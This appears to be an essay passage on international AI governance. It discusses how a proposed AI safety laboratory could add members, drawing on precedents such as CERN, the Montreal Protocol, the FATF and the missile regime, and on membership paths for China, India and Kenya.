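Politics slowed the group down a little. After Britain and the United States renamed their own institutes, some members used a mid-2025 meeting in Canada to block a proposal to rename the group (Yoo, 2025, *AI safety institutes remain focused despite politics, South Korean official says*). The members agreed on the present name in San Diego that December, and Britain became coordinator (UK government, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*). CAISI, the American member,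 hosted the San Diego meeting. Its parent agency, NIST (2026), said CAISI would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network's discussions.

In July 2026 the members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science met in Seoul and published their first joint guidance, *Best Practice* (2026). *Best Practice* is for outside evaluators who run automated tests, in which software grades a model's answers. It recommends that they decide exactly what they want to measure, check that an existing test measures it, get the model to perform as well as it can, and compare the automatic grades with human judgements.

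The guidance leaves out tests of AI agents, attempts to get past safeguards, and studies of whether a model helps people do dangerous things. It also doesn't cover how likely a model is to misbehave or how to interpret results. A safety laboratory would spend much of its time on these subjects. The members may have avoided them because the methods are immature rather than because they disagreed, and they plan to work on agents next. Still, they took a long time, 20 months, to agree on one of the easier kinds of test.

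The members wrote the guidance for businesses and governments "in the Network and outside of it", so a tester in Brazil can use it without joining. Non-members can also have fairly close contact with the Network's work. The UK AI Security Institute said the Network would meet at India's summit in February 2026, although India is not a member. Kenya is a member but seems to have missed the 2025 meeting in Vancouver, since the Australian Department of Industry names nine representatives in the official photograph, one for each of the other members.

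Adding members has drawbacks. CSIS warned that collaboration takes up the time of the few officials who know the subject. The founding institutes also differed greatly in funding and powers. CFG's *The global AI safety institute network, explained* put Britain's initial funding at over £100 million and America's at $10 million for 2024/25, and noted that only the EU's AI Office had regulatory powers. A newcomer with two testers would bring useful knowledge of its own languages, but also another set of priorities. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) advised the members to concentrate on work that gains from collaboration, which is easier in a small group.

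### China's faster-growing organisation

The World AI Cooperation Organization has grown much faster. It had 29 original signatories in July 2026, including Russia, Brazil, and 10 African and 12 Asian countries, according to *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026). By 9 November, China's foreign ministry counted 38 founding members.

The comparison makes China's organisation look better than it is, because signing an agreement takes much less effort than running joint tests. China had only just become the first country to ratify the agreement, and the ministry was still promising to get the organisation operating. The ministry said the organisation would focus on practical cooperation and training for the Global South.

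China also used founder status as an incentive, and the nine countries that joined after the signing ceremony still count as founders. It has done the same with the International Organization for Mediation, which settles disputes. According to Xinhua's *China expects more countries to join IOMed on its first anniversary* (2026), the number of "founding member states" had risen to 48 a year after the organisation was established. The AI Safety Project could also keep its list of founders open for a year or two, since the title costs nothing to grant and ministers can announce it at home.

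### What happened to earlier groups

| Institution | Founders | Later membership | What drew others in | Who stayed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERN | 12 countries, 1954 | 25 by 2025 | Machines too expensive for one country | The United States, China and Japan, though all take part in experiments |
| Montreal Protocol | About two dozen signatories, 1987 | Every UN member by 2009 | Money, extra time, substitutes and trade limits | Nobody |
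| Financial Action Task Force | 16 members, 1989 | 40 by 2023 | A say over the rules; fear of blacklisting | Most of the countries that apply its standards |
| Missile Technology Control Regime | 7 countries, 1987 | 35 by 2016 | Technology trade, standing and relief from sanctions | China, Pakistan and several EU countries |
| Global Partnership on AI | 15 members, 2020 | 29 by the end of 2022; joined with the OECD's AI work in 2024 | Expert projects and a place in early AI diplomacy | China and Russia |

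CERN had 12 members at its founding in 1954 and only 13 in 1984. In between, Yugoslavia left, and Spain joined, left and came back. Most of CERN's growth came after the Cold War, when central and eastern European countries joined, and in 2010 it opened full membership to countries outside Europe. A laboratory can also get money and talent from a country that never joins. The United States never became a member, but it contributed $531 million to the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's biggest machine, and many American physicists use it.

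ITER, the other model for the Safety Project, expanded before its members signed the final agreement. The United States, the Soviet Union, Japan and the European Community began the design work in the 1980s. China and South Korea joined in 2003 and India in 2005, so all three helped settle the terms. The seven members signed the agreement in 2006, and no new member has joined since.

The Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is the only one of these groups that grew to include every country. China and India refused to join on the original terms because they would have had to give up cheap refrigerants that rich countries had used for decades. In 1990 the members created a fund to pay poorer countries' extra costs of complying. They set its first three-year budget at $160 million and promised up to $80 million more if China and India joined. China joined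 in 1991 and India in 1992. The original treaty had already given developing countries ten extra years to comply and restricted trade with non-members. Chemical companies were also developing substitutes, which made joining cheaper every year.

The Financial Action Task Force sets standards against money laundering. The G7 founded it with eight other countries and the European Commission, and it had 28 members by 1992. In 2000 it began publishing a blacklist of uncooperative jurisdictions, and banks became warier of doing business with them. Russia, Israel and Indonesia were all on the list before they became members. More than 200 jurisdictions have now committed to the standards. Ho and colleagues say that many non-members adopt them because they see this as in their own interests, and the blacklist is one reason it is.

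The Missile Technology Control Regime is an informal agreement to limit exports of missiles that could carry weapons of mass destruction. The G7 countries started it, and it had 34 members by 2004. Since then only India has joined. Every member must agree to admit a new one. China applied in 2004 but has not been admitted, partly because of doubts about its missile exports. The rule has also kept out several EU countries that are not considered dangerous.

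These five groups are easy to remember because they lasted. A fair estimate of how often small groups grow would also have to count those that disappeared, and nobody keeps a good list of them. The Global Partnership on AI found members easily but had trouble giving them something they couldn't get elsewhere. *International AI Institutions* recounts that France and Canada first imagined it in 2018 as a scientific panel like the one on climate change. It began in 2020 as a looser partnership of 15 members and nearly doubled in less than three years. But its expert reports had little visible effect on policy, its work overlapped with the OECD's, and in 2024 the two combined their programmes.

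### Deep first, or broad first?

In 1998, the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom made the best-known argument for starting small. They argued that the least ambitious members weaken an agreement if everybody joins at the start. The most ambitious states can instead start alone, set a demanding level of cooperation, and admit others as they become willing to accept it.

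In a simplified version, seven governments prefer strengths of 10, 9, 8, 5, 4, 2 and 1 for a joint effort. Members choose the strength by majority vote, and a government joins only if the chosen strength is at most 4 points above the one it prefers.

| How the group forms | Members | Strength chosen | Total effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven start together | 7 | 5 | 35 |
| The three keenest start alone | 3 | 9 | 27 |
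| The government that wants 5 joins them | 4 | 9 | 36 |
| Another comes to want 5 instead of 4, and joins | 5 | 8 | 40 |

The small group overtakes the large one as soon as it gains a fifth member, but two governments never join. Adding the fifth member also lowers the agreement's strength from 9 to 8, so the most eager founder has to decide whether the extra help is worth a weaker agreement. If the founders refuse to weaken it, the group stays at four members.

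The economist William Nordhaus was less hopeful about voluntary growth. In a 2015 model of climate agreements, he found that without penalties on outsiders, no stable group of countries would cut emissions by much more than they would have anyway, because each country did better by staying out and benefiting from the others' cuts. When members put a small tariff on all imports from non-members, a large group became stable because staying out cost more than joining.

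Downs, Rocke and Barsoom worried mainly that reluctant members would weaken an agreement, while Nordhaus worried that some countries would never pay at all. A safety laboratory faces both problems. Countries that don't fund it can still use its published findings, just as they can benefit from cleaner air that others pay for, so Nordhaus's reasoning suggests that few governments will volunteer to pay. The history of CERN fits that fairly well, since 12 countries paid for thirty years and hardly any others offered to.

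A research project can survive this more easily than a climate agreement can, because its founders mainly need other countries to use the findings rather than make costly emissions cuts. The founders may even gain enough from wider use to subsidise it, as the six-state example showed.

Some countries that join late will object more to rules and research plans they had no part in choosing than to the cost. India, for example, joined the Montreal Protocol five years after the first governments signed, once the members had changed the terms. It took 29 years to join the Missile Technology Control Regime, which it had long criticised as discriminatory and whose basic guidelines did not change for it. Missiles are more sensitive than refrigerants, so the rules don't explain the whole difference. But founders who want India to join within five years would be wise to leave some terms open for it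 to negotiate.

### Ways to attract new members

Associate status is probably the most useful tool for expanding a laboratory's membership. A country can become an associate member of CERN for as little as a tenth of the cost of full membership. Its scientists can apply for some jobs and its companies can bid for some contracts, but the country has no vote in the governing council. This lets a finance ministry try the arrangement before committing much money. The risk is that associates never become full members, because they already have most of what they want.

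**Computing power** is also a suitable incentive for joining the Project, because it is limited and the laboratory can ration it. A university in Nairobi or Chennai may learn about a new test from a published paper but be unable to afford to run it on a large model. Reserved computing time would give its government a reason to join, and the laboratory could still publish its findings. Ho and colleagues suggested access to computing resources as an incentive for joining their proposed rule-making body, but it suits a laboratory at least as well.

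They proposed **licences** for commercially valuable inventions as the incentive to join the Safety Project itself, and pointed to how CERN handles its inventions. It would be hard to decide which inventions to keep for members and which to publish as safety findings. Suppose researchers found a way to make models more reliable that also halved the cost of training them. Members would want to keep it, but everyone would be safer if all developers used it. The founders should agree in advance to publish anything that substantially reduces risk, even if it would also make money. That might leave few valuable inventions to license, and nobody could predict them when deciding whether to join, so licences are likely to be a weak incentive.

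**Funds for poorer members** worked well for the Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty, and would be cheaper for an AI safety project. The Montreal fund helped pay for new refrigerators and factories, while a fund for a safety laboratory would mostly cover salaries, travel and computing for a few dozen visiting scientists.

**Penalties on outsiders** don't suit a research project. If the laboratory withheld its tests from Chinese developers, their models would become more dangerous to everyone, including the founders. Penalties make more sense for a body that sets rules. Ho and colleagues suggest that states could refuse AI imports from countries without a safety certificate, much as they can bar airlines from countries that fail aviation standards. Governments might one day base such bans on the laboratory's tests, but the laboratory should stay out of those decisions, because scientists in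 a country facing a ban would have good reason to distrust its results.

### A staged plan for the Safety Project

The founders could combine the useful tools in four levels of participation:

| Level | What participants get | What the Project asks of them | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Findings, ordinary tests, software, online courses and public meetings | Nothing | No decision needed |
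| Associate | Computing time, places for visiting staff and a seat without a vote | A tenth of the full fee and a national body to work with | A majority of members |
| Full member | A vote on budgets and research topics, and cheap licences | The full fee and regular sharing of test results and serious incidents | Two-thirds of members |
| Cleared access | Dangerous test material, unreleased models or model weights | Security checks on each person and site | A security board and the model's owner |

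The open level should start on the first day, because it does the most to spread the results and doesn't depend on diplomacy. The main exception is material that could do harm. According to AISI, Canada's safety institute similarly recommends that evaluators be open about an evaluation's purpose and methods, but use "selective disclosure" for test data on weapons and hacking and for ways around safeguards.

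The project should grant cleared access to individuals rather than to countries. A full member might have no cleared staff, while a trusted scientist from an associate country might study a model's weights at a secure site. The project could then admit more countries without a matching increase in the number of people who could leak a model. Votes on new members would also be less tense, because admitting a country would not give its government anyone's secrets.

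The missile regime is a good argument against requiring every member's consent. If each member independently had a 5 per cent chance of objecting to an applicant, a group of ten would admit it about 60 per cent of the time and a group of 34 only about 17 per cent. Under a two-thirds rule, four of the ten would have to object to block it, which would happen about once in a thousand cases. In practice allies often object together, so the real difference would be smaller. A large funder could still threaten to leave under any voting rule.

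Full membership should depend on an applicant's conduct. An applicant could spend two years as an associate, run the Project's tests on models developed in its country, report the results and pay its fees on time. The Global Partnership on AI asked its members to share democratic values, which was reasonable for a political partnership. The same requirement in the Safety Project would permanently exclude the country that publishes the strongest open-weight models. The Financial Action Task Force is a better guide because it examines how well an applicant applies the Task Force's standards. The Safety Project would only need evidence that the country's developers had tried the methods, not national regulation.

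Fees could be proportional to the size of each member's economy, roughly as they are at CERN. If the United States, Britain, Canada, India and Kenya shared a budget of £100 million a year this way, the United States would pay about £75 million, India about £10 million and Kenya about £300,000. The United States might ask for a cap on its share, and the others should probably agree to one, because a laboratory that gets three-quarters of its money from one government is easy to shut down.

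The founders should also promise a full review in the third year, when every member would vote on the research programme and on where to open a second site. Until then, they could leave a fifth of the research budget unassigned so that new members still have some real decisions to make.

### How China might join

Chinese developers and scientists could take part without a vote on China's membership. Developers could use the open level from the first day without asking permission. The separate testing programme described earlier could run alongside it, with Chinese and Western scientists designing tests together for open-weight models.

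Associate status would be the first political test. China has gone through a similar process at the Financial Action Task Force, where it became an observer in 2005 and a full member in 2007. The Missile Technology Control Regime is a discouraging precedent, because China promised to follow its guidelines in the early 1990s, after American sanctions on Chinese companies, but has never been admitted. The outcomes differed partly because financial standards are public, while members of the missile regime share intelligence about who is buying what. The less secret information the Project shares with ordinary members, the more it will resemble the task force.

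The other members would most want early access to China's models. If a Chinese lab let the Project test an open-weight model a few weeks before release, the lab could fix a dangerous flaw before anyone could download the model. No other country could offer anything as useful. In return, China might ask for computing time, which the United States would almost certainly refuse if it meant advanced American chips. A vote on research topics and senior scientific posts would be easier to grant.

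China may not want to join on any terms, now that it has its own organisation with 38 members. The Project could still agree with that organisation to exchange tests and training materials, and countries that belonged to both could help. This would be much less than membership, but it would introduce the methods to developers who might otherwise never see them.

### How India might join

India is the most promising large country for early full membership. It became an observer at CERN in 2002 and an associate member in 2017, and it pays for about 9 per cent of ITER's construction, mostly by supplying components. It was also a founding member of the Global Partnership on AI. Indian governments have been willing to join expensive scientific projects abroad, provided they get a reasonable role in them.

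Fear of AI is unlikely to persuade India, since few Indians told Pew they were mainly concerned about it. In *India Prepares for February 2026 AI Impact Summit*, a feature from an Indian defence think tank, Lele and Pradhan (2026) favour voluntary mechanisms, equal participation and results that suit India's strategic interests. The summit produced plans for a network on AI in science that would pool resources and widen access, according to *Minister Josephine Teo’s Visit to India for India AI Impact Summit* (MDDI, 2026), a factsheet from Singapore's digital ministry. The Safety Project could appeal to these interests by offering computing time, jobs for Indian engineers and a second site in Bengaluru or Hyderabad.

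India could pay part of its £10 million in kind, as it does at ITER. Its engineers could build and run tests in Hindi, Tamil, Bengali and other languages that the founders' staff would struggle to cover. Ideally India would join the talks before the founders signed anything, because it might object to decisions made without it. If the talks had already finished, it could enter as an associate and use the third-year review to bargain for full membership.

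### How Kenya might join

Kenya's problem is different. As a founder of the Network, it has always had a seat, but it needs people to fill it. If it did miss the Vancouver meeting, a shortage of staff or travel money would be a likely reason.

Kenya has also been held to rules that others wrote. In February 2024 the Financial Action Task Force put it on the "grey list" of countries under closer monitoring, which can make it harder for banks to do business abroad. Kenya is not a member of the task force, only of a regional partner. Kenyan officials might reasonably worry that voluntary safety tests would one day become a condition of selling software to Europe, and so want to help write the tests.

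The Project should offer Kenya full membership straight away, with a common fund paying its £300,000 fee for the first few years. The fund could also pay for five Kenyan scientists to work at the laboratory and for a small team in Nairobi. In return, the Project would get people who could test whether a model's safeguards work in Kiswahili, which well over 100 million people speak. Some scientists might take better-paid jobs abroad after their training, so it would help to require that each post be based partly in Kenya.

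China's organisation, WAICO, will compete for the attention of countries like Kenya. Kenya's neighbour Ethiopia has already joined. Xinhua's *Ethiopia commits to enhanced global AI cooperation with WAICO membership* (2026) reports that the Ethiopian technology ministry presents membership as a commitment to AI, digital transformation and international cooperation. A country can belong to both WAICO and the safety project, and the project's founders would be unwise to make Kenya choose. They would do better to answer its emails quickly, pay its scientists properly and publish results its government can use.
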